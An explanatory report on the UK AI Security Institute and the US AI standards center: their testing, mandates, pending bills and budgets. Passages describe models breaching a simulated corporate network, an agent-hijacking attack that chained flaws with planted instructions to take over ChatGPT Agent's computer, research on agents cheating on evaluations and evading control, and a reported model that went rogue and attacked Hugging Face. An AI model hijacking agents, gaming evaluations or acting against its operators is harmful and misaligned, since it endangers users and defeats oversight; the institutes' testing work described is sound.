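# Government institutes for studying advanced AI, and public-private research consortia as a model

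## What these institutes and consortia are

A government AI institute is a public body that tests and studies the most capable AI systems, usually with the cooperation of the companies that build them. The best known are British and American. The AI Security Institute (the UK institute) is a research unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the US center) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Both concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and rely on agreements with developers to see them before release.

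Research consortia are older than government AI institutes. In a consortium, several organizations, often commercial rivals, pool money, staff or data for research under common rules, and a government may join as a funder or a member. The record of consortia in other industries matters for AI because they have already had to settle what a government and a group of companies owe each other when they do research together.

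### One test, from access to report

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network where people or AI models can practise attacks without harming anyone. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, the designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. They planted none in Zero Energy because, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), they wanted a model to have to find a route that its examiners did not know of.

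OpenAI gave the institute access to its models, including a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The testers worked with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, because refusals would have kept them from learning what the models could do. They also kept the internet off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end (an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

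A setup error started the models further inside the network than the staff had intended, though without login credentials, and there was no human security team for them to evade. So the test did not show that a member of the public could do the same to a real company with the product on sale. But the institute described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The models had carried out original security research of a kind the staff had not seen before, and the staff suspected there was more to find.

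The findings were then used in a fairly typical way. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, received them before a speech on 30 November about keeping AI under human control, and the institute published them the next day, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, then advised organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that the public version has stricter safeguards.

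### Regulators, grant agencies and standards bodies

During that sequence, the institute never ruled on whether OpenAI could sell the model. A regulator makes or enforces rules and can punish a company for breaking them. The UK institute gives its findings to developers, who can then strengthen their safeguards, but it neither approves nor bans models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* notes. The AI Security Institute's own *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not want to impose requirements. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, took the same position in May 2025. He wanted somewhere people could go to learn whether anyone had checked a model, but added that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards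 and Innovation*.

The UK's AI Security Institute sometimes acts as a grant agency. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 outside projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their makers intend. But its staff also design tests, attack companies' safeguards and write software, including Inspect, a free tool that other researchers use to run AI evaluations.

The line between these institutes and standards bodies is less clear. A standards body brings firms together to write specifications that they agree to follow, so that, for instance, two laboratories measuring the same thing get comparable answers. The US center is part of an agency that has long done this kind of work, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists helping with voluntary industry standards among the center's tasks, along with testing models for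 risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The center's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, is open for public comment until February 2027. The UK institute hopes the good practice it works out with developers will eventually feed into formal standards. In both countries, the institute supplies measurements and methods that a standard could use, but companies are not required to adopt them.

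### Why governments wanted the expertise in-house

A minister who wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon can ask the developer, but the developer has a commercial interest in the answer. Checking that answer requires access to the model, people who know how to test it, and some understanding of how the company built it. A handful of companies have most of these resources. Britain is not home to any major AI developer, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American).

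Britain's AI Security Institute recruited from DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which also helped it win the companies' trust, according to CEPA, a think tank. The institute says it was set up to run "like a startup in the government". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the official reason in December 2025, saying that scientists inside government could follow AI systems as they develop and "not after the fact" (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

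Hiring does much to fix a shortage of people, but much less to give an institute access to models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it up, so the US center could assess GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But the strongest American models are closed. In September 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without letting the UK institute test it first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Narayan, who announced a month later that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

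The companies also need what governments know about weapons, hostile states' hackers and defending a national network. Much of this knowledge sits in public agencies, and some of it is secret. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes an example. OpenAI gave the US center early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and the center's staff later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws but at first thought them useless to an attacker, because other protections stood in the way. Then they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the AI system reads. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged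 in. A company's own security staff might have found this eventually, but it took knowledge of both conventional hacking and AI agents, which the center's staff had.

### The changing names

The UK institute began as a taskforce in April 2023. That November, Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the AI Safety Institute, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* presented the new name as a better match for what the public would expect of such a body: research on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, with no role in judging bias or free speech. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* read the change mainly as an attempt to please the new Trump administration, but also as a return to catastrophic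 risks. Both readings could be right. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the time that it still took seriously the risk of losing control of very capable systems, so its work extends beyond crime and espionage.

The American body has had three names. The government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 it and its British counterpart jointly tested models before their release. In June 2025 Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, still within NIST. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) quotes the head of an advocacy group who welcomed this as the same core mission under a new name. By 12 October 2026, when the UK institute referred to it in print, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That last change was mostly one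 of wording. NIST (2025) described the center as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems, and the current description only replaces "AI" with "SI".

The substitution comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes a clause that commits the executive branch to "not acknowledge" the older terms wherever the order applies.

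This invites a serious misunderstanding, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word in this sense when he warned in late 2026 about keeping control of superintelligence. The federal term has no such threshold. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the order uses "SI" for whatever US law already covers as artificial intelligence, namely a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter would plausibly qualify. So the "SI systems" on the US center's website are just AI systems, and the center's new name doesn't show that it now studies only machines smarter than people.

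Official documents will use both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" (SI) for some time. The order does not change statutes or require agencies to revise earlier regulations, contracts or grants. Trump gave the White House's science and technology adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI and assess whether the laws should also change, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Usage varies even within the executive branch. When the Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, half of the 12 projects listed by its Office of Science had "AI" in their names.

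### Consortia and the vocabulary of sharing

Rivals in a consortium usually share precompetitive research, which is useful to the whole industry and does not decide who wins customers. In AI, a reliable way of measuring uplift would qualify, since every developer could use it and none would sell more because of it, but a recipe for training a better model would not. Some work is harder to classify. For example, a method that makes AI agents much harder to hijack helps the public and is also a selling point. How much members are willing to contribute depends on where they draw the line. NIST's AI consortium has six task groups on measurement and evaluation, which are among the most precompetitive topics in AI.

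Joint work can also produce inventions. The owner of an invention may grant a license, which is permission for someone else to use it. A license can be exclusive to one user or nonexclusive, which leaves the owner free to license others. Data can be licensed too. Some licenses are free, and others require a royalty, a payment that is usually a share of sales. At a royalty of 3 percent, a company that sold $10 million worth of a licensed testing tool would owe the owner $300,000.

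A US federal laboratory that wants to do research with an outside partner often signs a contract called a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot give the partner money, and the two sides agree in advance what happens to the results. The US center has signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit.

These terms matter because a government and the AI companies each have knowledge that the other lacks, and to cooperate they must agree on who pays, who sees the results and who profits. Zero Energy was cheap to solve but took public employees five months to build, and OpenAI's competitors could read the published findings without having contributed anything. Government staff also helped make ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product, more secure. If a joint project produced a monitoring tool that every AI company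 wanted to buy, the partners would have to decide whether the company that helped invent it could keep it from rivals, and whether taxpayers should get a share of the sales. American chipmakers and the federal government had to settle similar questions in the 1980s, when they set up the semiconductor consortium Sematech.

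## Mandates, legal basis and place in government

No statute sets out the duties of the UK institute or the US center. Each publishes its own list of tasks, which ministers or officials can change without a legislature's approval. The table compares the AI Security Institute's list with NIST's.

| Task | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests leading systems before and after release | Leads unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements, mainly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
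| Research | Studies safeguards, alignment, control, AI autonomy, influence on people and the resilience of society; funds outside projects | Develops evaluation methods and guidance on measuring and improving security |
| Standards | No separate task | Helps industry write voluntary standards, together with other NIST staff |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Assesses adversaries' systems for capability, backdoors and foreign influence; tracks the adoption of foreign systems |
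| Advice | Informs policymakers about new capabilities and risks | Coordinates evaluations with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the White House science office |
| Representation abroad | Shares findings with allied governments | Opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments; works for US dominance of international standards |

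The two bodies serve different people. The UK institute exists to inform governments so that they can protect the public. The US center's description mentions industry first, and its list of tasks does not include advising the president or Congress. The center coordinates with other agencies on how to run evaluations, but not on what to do about the results.

They also differ on loss of control. British staff study how well AI systems can do AI research independently, copy themselves and evade attempts to control them. The American list omits this, though the center's work is somewhat broader than the list. The center has published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

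The US body's list of tasks took its present shape in June 2025 and did not change when the body was renamed in autumn 2026. When the Commerce Department announced the body in November 2023, it was meant to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks and known harms. Lutnick's June 2025 list left out content authentication and the test environments for researchers, narrowed the risks to "demonstrable" ones, and added the tasks about adversaries' models and foreign regulation.

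The center seems to have changed less than Wallsten (2026) suggests in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, which describes a complete transformation from safety to deregulation. The only task on the list that concerns deregulation is about foreign governments, and the center continued to test American frontier models. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who has led the House effort to write the center into law, said in January 2026 that it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, MeriTalk reported.

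But Obernolte and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, disagreed at that hearing about what the center is for. Obernolte valued its model evaluations because regulators of particular industries could use them. Kratsios wanted it to concentrate on what NIST is "really good at", meaning standards. If the center followed his advice closely, it would do less of the work it shares with the UK institute.

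### Three legal forms

British ministers created the UK institute by their own decision, without legislation, and they can change it the same way, as they did in February 2025. This allowed them to turn the original taskforce into an institute within seven months, but it left the institute with no legal right to see a model, question a company's staff or fine anyone.

The US center is in nearly the same position. NIST has a statutory basis and Congress appropriates money for the center, but no law requires the center to exist or defines its duties. The Commerce Secretary could therefore rename it and give it a new list of tasks in June 2025.

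The European Union's AI Office gets its powers from a statute, the AI Act of 2024. The office is part of the European Commission, which has the exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models and does so through the office. If the office suspects that a model could cause large-scale harm, it can demand documents from the developer and test the model itself, and the Commission can require access to the source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's original timetable made these fines available from August 2026.

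So a developer can legally decline a British test but not a European evaluation. But the Act does not require the office to approve each new model before release, and statutory powers can still weaken. Wallsten points out that the EU has proposed delaying some of the Act's deadlines and has withdrawn a planned companion law on liability.

Other governments have placed their institutes inside existing agencies. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on cybersecurity and ran national examinations for computing professionals. Several ministries helped steer the institute. Its early products were mostly guidance, including a guide to evaluating AI safety and another on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A host agency gives a new institute premises, administrators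 and a reputation, but the host's usual business can also shape the institute's work. The US center partly fits this pattern, as Kratsios argued that it should work on standards because NIST is good at them.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

A case that arose in June 2026 clearly fell within the US center's task list, but the center played only a small part in it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Both were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order formally came from the department that houses the center, but Transformer attributes the actual decision to a fight for influence among people close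 to the president: the former AI czar David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

Chris Fall, who led the center at the time, reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do. The center's staff seem to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But when the White House first responded to Mythos, Fall was not among the seven officials Politico named as weighing in. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The center was just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

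Transformer says only that the evaluations "seem" to have had little influence, and Fall's briefings may have mattered more than outsiders could see. But no law required anyone in the government or at Anthropic to heed any of the center's findings.

The UK institute's powers are no stronger than the US center's, yet it seems to have more influence. The developers of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable published a system card or model card for each, describing the model and its tests. Transformer found that these documents list several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute's staff and none discovered by the US center. The comparison covers only a few models from one season, and OpenAI had credited the US center in 2025 with finding the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But it fits with how quickly the Prime Minister and the National Cyber Security Centre took up the Zero Energy findings.

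The UK institute's influence comes partly from its staff's ties to the rest of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Its mandate therefore matters less than who holds which job, and this influence could disappear with a change of prime minister.

### Reporting to the White House

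In November 2026 the US center seemed to be moving closer to the president. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former government officials who knew of the conversations and said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

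Some critics fear this will politicize judgments on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think the center could gain prominence, and perhaps funding, by being closer to Trump.

The events of June support both readings. The center kept its distance from the White House, and most of the people who made the decision worked there or had influence there. A direct line to the White House might have helped the center. But the White House had removed the center's newly chosen director in April after four days, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. If the center's findings reach only the White House, officials there can soften or shelve them without anyone outside knowing. The loss of independence would be much easier to accept if the center could still publish.

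On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a second body, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. The Force is also expected to look at how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its remit overlaps with the center's on cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards.

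Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. The other three leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. They report directly to Trump and Wiles. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* describes the Force as the government's primary liaison with industry, civil society and safety advocates. The center describes its own role toward industry in almost the same way, so AI companies may be unsure which of the two to contact.

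The Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed an accord with Trump that included outside audits, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The deadline therefore seems to depend on the companies wanting to stay on good terms with the president. At least while they do, it may influence them more than any request the center could make. The Force itself may not last, since TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter allows the Force's work to continue or move elsewhere.

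### Bills to put the US center into law

Members of Congress have been trying to give the center a basis in statute since 2024. That September, a House committee approved a bill to do so. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its supporters. A Senate committee approved an early version of the Future of AI Innovation Act the same year, but neither bill became law. Some of the 2026 proposals would make the existing voluntary body permanent, and the rest would set up a regulator.

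| Proposal | Place in government | Power over AI companies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | NIST | None | Through House committee on 25 June; no floor vote |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | NIST | None | Introduced in the Senate on 26 February |
| Great American AI Act | Commerce Department, outside NIST | Licenses the auditors that companies must have | Discussion draft, never introduced |
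| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Department | Can block dangerous models | Introduced in July; sponsor's revision in November |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Approves advanced models before release | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department, with a role for the center | Sets safety standards, tests inside companies, can block models | Discussion draft |

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the body again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate American and foreign systems, and support voluntary standards. It could also run classified evaluations, which are not on its current task list.

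The larger change would be in the center's standing. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), drafted three days before the vote, would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council. If this had been law, Fall would have had a strong claim to join the discussions about Mythos. Bessent and Wiles could still have overruled him, because the bill gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power.

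Under the bill, the center could not publish what a company gave it without that company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the activity it concerned. This would make sharing safer for developers, but it would also mean that a developer's own evidence of a danger could not support a rule against that danger. The bill would make publishing evaluations optional, so it would not by itself reverse the halt of June 2026.

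The committee's text also sets an expiry date five years after enactment and lets the Commerce Secretary decide whether to study moving the center out of NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with finding faults in a booming industry's products. The Energy Department has national security staff and supercomputers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, interviewed by Transformer, expects that the center could do roughly its present work "a little bit better" with the bill's $20 million a year.

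U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is closer to the 2023 plan. It gives the center the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The center's functions include detecting and labeling AI-generated content and building test environments, both of which Lutnick had dropped from his list. Other functions have little to do with frontier models, such as keeping a list of occupations in which the country should train more people.

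The bill would also require NIST's director to set up, within 180 days of enactment, a consortium of academics, federal laboratories, companies of all sizes and civil society groups to support the center. The director would have to consult the consortium at least once a quarter and report to Congress each year on what its members had contributed. NIST already runs an AI consortium, so this would largely make an existing practice mandatory. The consortium clause does not cover fees, inventions or members' rights to the results, so NIST and the members would have to settle those terms.

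Under the same bill, only the company and the center could see material that the company marks as confidential. The center could share information with other agencies only in aggregated, anonymous form. If testers found that a particular model could help build a chemical weapon, and the company had marked the relevant material as confidential, the testers might struggle to show the evidence to officials who deal with chemical weapons. In September, PolicyRisk's tracker entry *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) still listed the bill as only introduced. A broader House package, the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), would also establish the center.

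The Great American AI Act was a draft of nearly 300 pages from Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have moved the center out of NIST and had it license "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would audit the developers of frontier models. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* also lists evaluations and voluntary guidelines among the center's tasks. Developers would have needed a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow its recommendations. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. Most Democrats would not accept this, and the sponsors turned to smaller bills.

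The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It assigns its implementation to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates this office, which would have 180 days to produce regulations. The bill would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model.

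Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would let states keep stricter laws. The bill text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three main frontier proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

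The MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff of California, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as making the administration's current approach official. Their view has some merit, since the Commerce Department showed in June that it could take models off the market without a licensing law. A statute would at least give companies a procedure to follow. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on outside verification organizations for testing.

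The SAFE AI Act would have the government test AI models itself. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on 19 November, then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the public, or even the companies' own staff, could use them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

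This proposal would change the center most. It could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues take this to mean that it could ban fully automated AI research. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months.

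Turning the center into a regulator could make it less useful in some ways. Developers now give it models by agreement, and they might volunteer less if it could punish them. The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators a right to test the models anyway, so the center would mainly lose things that laws can't easily require, such as frank conversations about half-understood problems. The events of June suggest that the voluntary arrangement has a drawback too, since the center could examine a dangerous model without anyone having to act on its findings.

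Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security, rather than the Commerce Department, order companies to slow down or shut down the most powerful systems.

None of these bills was law in early December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That helps the stronger proposals, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump has resisted anything he thinks could hinder the industry. A modest bill that a committee has already backed unanimously may have a better chance than a licensing law.

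### The case for an institute outside government

Wallsten, head of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that this kind of work belongs in government. New public bodies are politically fragile, and the American institute lost its name and purpose within two years. Those that survive develop their own interests, resist reform, and depend on whoever controls their money and appointments. Universities are not much safer. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, a leading center of research on AI governance, in 2024. Industry-funded bodies tend toward whatever their funders can agree on.

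Wallsten proposes a freestanding institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year. Donors could never take back its endowment, it would be away from political capitals, and the scholars would choose their own subjects. The model is the RAND Corporation, where researchers after the Second World War developed much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, including "second-strike capability", the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Wallsten thinks AI governance lacks concepts of this kind and no existing institution has the time to develop them. He admits RAND also made catastrophic misjudgments about Vietnam and had great influence without democratic oversight.

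The evidence that these institutes are fragile is mixed. Wallsten cites the UK institute's change of name as a sign of fragility, but the institute kept its research on loss of control and still tests the newest models. The US center supports the argument better, though more because of events in 2026 than because of the renaming Wallsten describes. Within a few months, it lost a director to White House intervention and lost the freedom to publish.

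The usual argument for putting an institute inside government is that outsiders lack access and authority. The AI Security Institute says its close work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", and OpenAI let the institute's staff attack a model with the cyber safeguards switched off. Companies have reasons to give a government this access that they would not have for a group of 14 scholars. Government staff can also use secret intelligence, and ministers can act on the staff's findings.

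Wallsten's proposal avoids part of this problem, because the scholars would study actors, incentives and institutions and would not need proprietary models or training data. That seems right for a theory of how rival developers behave in a race. It is less convincing for assessing whether companies' safety frameworks constrain them and for establishing agreed facts after an accident, which the institute is also supposed to do. Companies hold much of the evidence for both and could refuse to share it. RAND had an advantage here, since it grew out of an Air Force project and did much of its work for the military.

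A law can give outsiders access, which is the purpose of the verification organizations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR proposals. Their auditors would see things that Wallsten's scholars could not. But if a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor depends on the developer for business, and an endowment is meant to remove that kind of dependence.

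## Budgets and staff

The UK government funds its institute through a settlement that ministers revisit every few years, Congress funds the US center one year at a time, and neither institute has an endowment.

### British money

In April 2023 the British government promised the original taskforce £100 million in initial funding. The institute's present funding dates from the Spending Review of June 2025, when the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. The institute's share was £240 million of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In a plan published that October, the institute's parent department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the financial year ending in March 2026 and £60 million for each of the four years to March 2030.

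The settlement was a slight cut. Planned funding fell by 9 percent and then stayed flat, so inflation would reduce its real value each year. A footnote in the plan describes the money as enough to "maintain current operations". In June 2026, the institute's *About* page still advertised £66 million a year, although the planned figure for that year was £60 million.

In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million to the institute's budget. The years this covers do not seem to have been published. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives a three-year period for a smaller award to another new body, the AI Economics Institute, but none for the £120 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments*, on the Budget as delivered, repeats the sum without dates. If the money were spread evenly over the three full financial years left in the settlement,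 the institute would have £100 million a year instead of £60 million.

Multi-year totals cause confusion when they are compared with annual budgets. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute had £360 million in government funding, and contrasted this with the roughly $10 million the US center would receive "this year". At about £60 million a year, the £360 million must cover several years, so the gap in annual funding is much smaller than it appears.

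### American money

The US center received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (A US fiscal year begins in the previous October.) The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects, also lent it $10 million, spread over 2025 and 2026. Some articles give the center's 2026 budget as $15 million, which is that year's appropriation plus half the loan.

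Whether to count the loan is debatable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that has costed the center's work, includes it but notes that it had the narrower purpose of developing tests and practices to help federal agencies adopt AI safely. The loan also predates the center's current task list and was due to run out at the end of fiscal 2026. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

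Of the $55 million for NIST's research on AI and how to measure it, $10 million was for the center, according to a letter to congressional appropriators from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories (ARI, 2026). Some reports mistakenly give the full $55 million as the center's funding.

The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. About $11 million of that would keep the center running, and $16 million would pay for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese ones and assessments of AI progress in the US and abroad. Officials wrote the request before Anthropic's Mythos appeared.

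Obernolte's bill to put the center into law would allow $20 million a year, less than the White House wanted. At a hearing in July 2026, he said the right figure is "closer to $100 million". The hearing took place the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

FedScoop and Transformer give different reasons why the bill doesn't include $100 million. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment with that figure and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have voted for it. Transformer cites a House rule that bars bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Both could be true if Obernolte wanted the larger figure on record but knew it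 could not pass. The bill would only authorize spending, so Congress would have to provide the money separately and could provide less.

### How far apart the budgets are

In late October 2026 a dollar was worth about 75 pence, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The ratio between the British and American budgets depends on the year chosen for the British figure and the version chosen for the American one.

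| UK institute, per year | In dollars | US center, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025/26) | $88 million | $10 million (appropriation only) | 8.8 |
| £66 million (2025/26) | $88 million | $15 million (with the loan) | 5.9 |
| £60 million (2026/27) | $80 million | $10 million (appropriation only) | 8.0 |
| £60 million (2026/27) | $80 million | $27 million (2027 request) | 3.0 |

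Transformer's statement that the UK institute has "almost six times" the funding matches the second row, and ABC News's "one-eighth" matches the third. Both are correct, but the third row is the better guide to the center's regular budget. If the extra £120 million arrives over three years and Congress keeps the center's budget at $10 million, the ratio will rise to about 13.

The institutes' budgets don't fully reflect their capacity. The US center can draw on other NIST staff and on the Energy Department's weapons scientists, and their salaries don't appear in its budget. The UK institute similarly has access to computing power that its budget doesn't include.

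Australia's new AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, according to *Kate Conroy appointed inaugural general manager of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2026). This is less than even the US center gets, since an Australian dollar is worth less than an American one.

### What the money buys

In IFP's model of the US center, most of the budget would go to staff. A technical employee at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale earned about $195,000 in Washington in 2025. IFP estimates that benefits and other costs raise this to about $350,000. The center's $10 million would therefore employ about 28 people if none of it were spent on computers or contractors.

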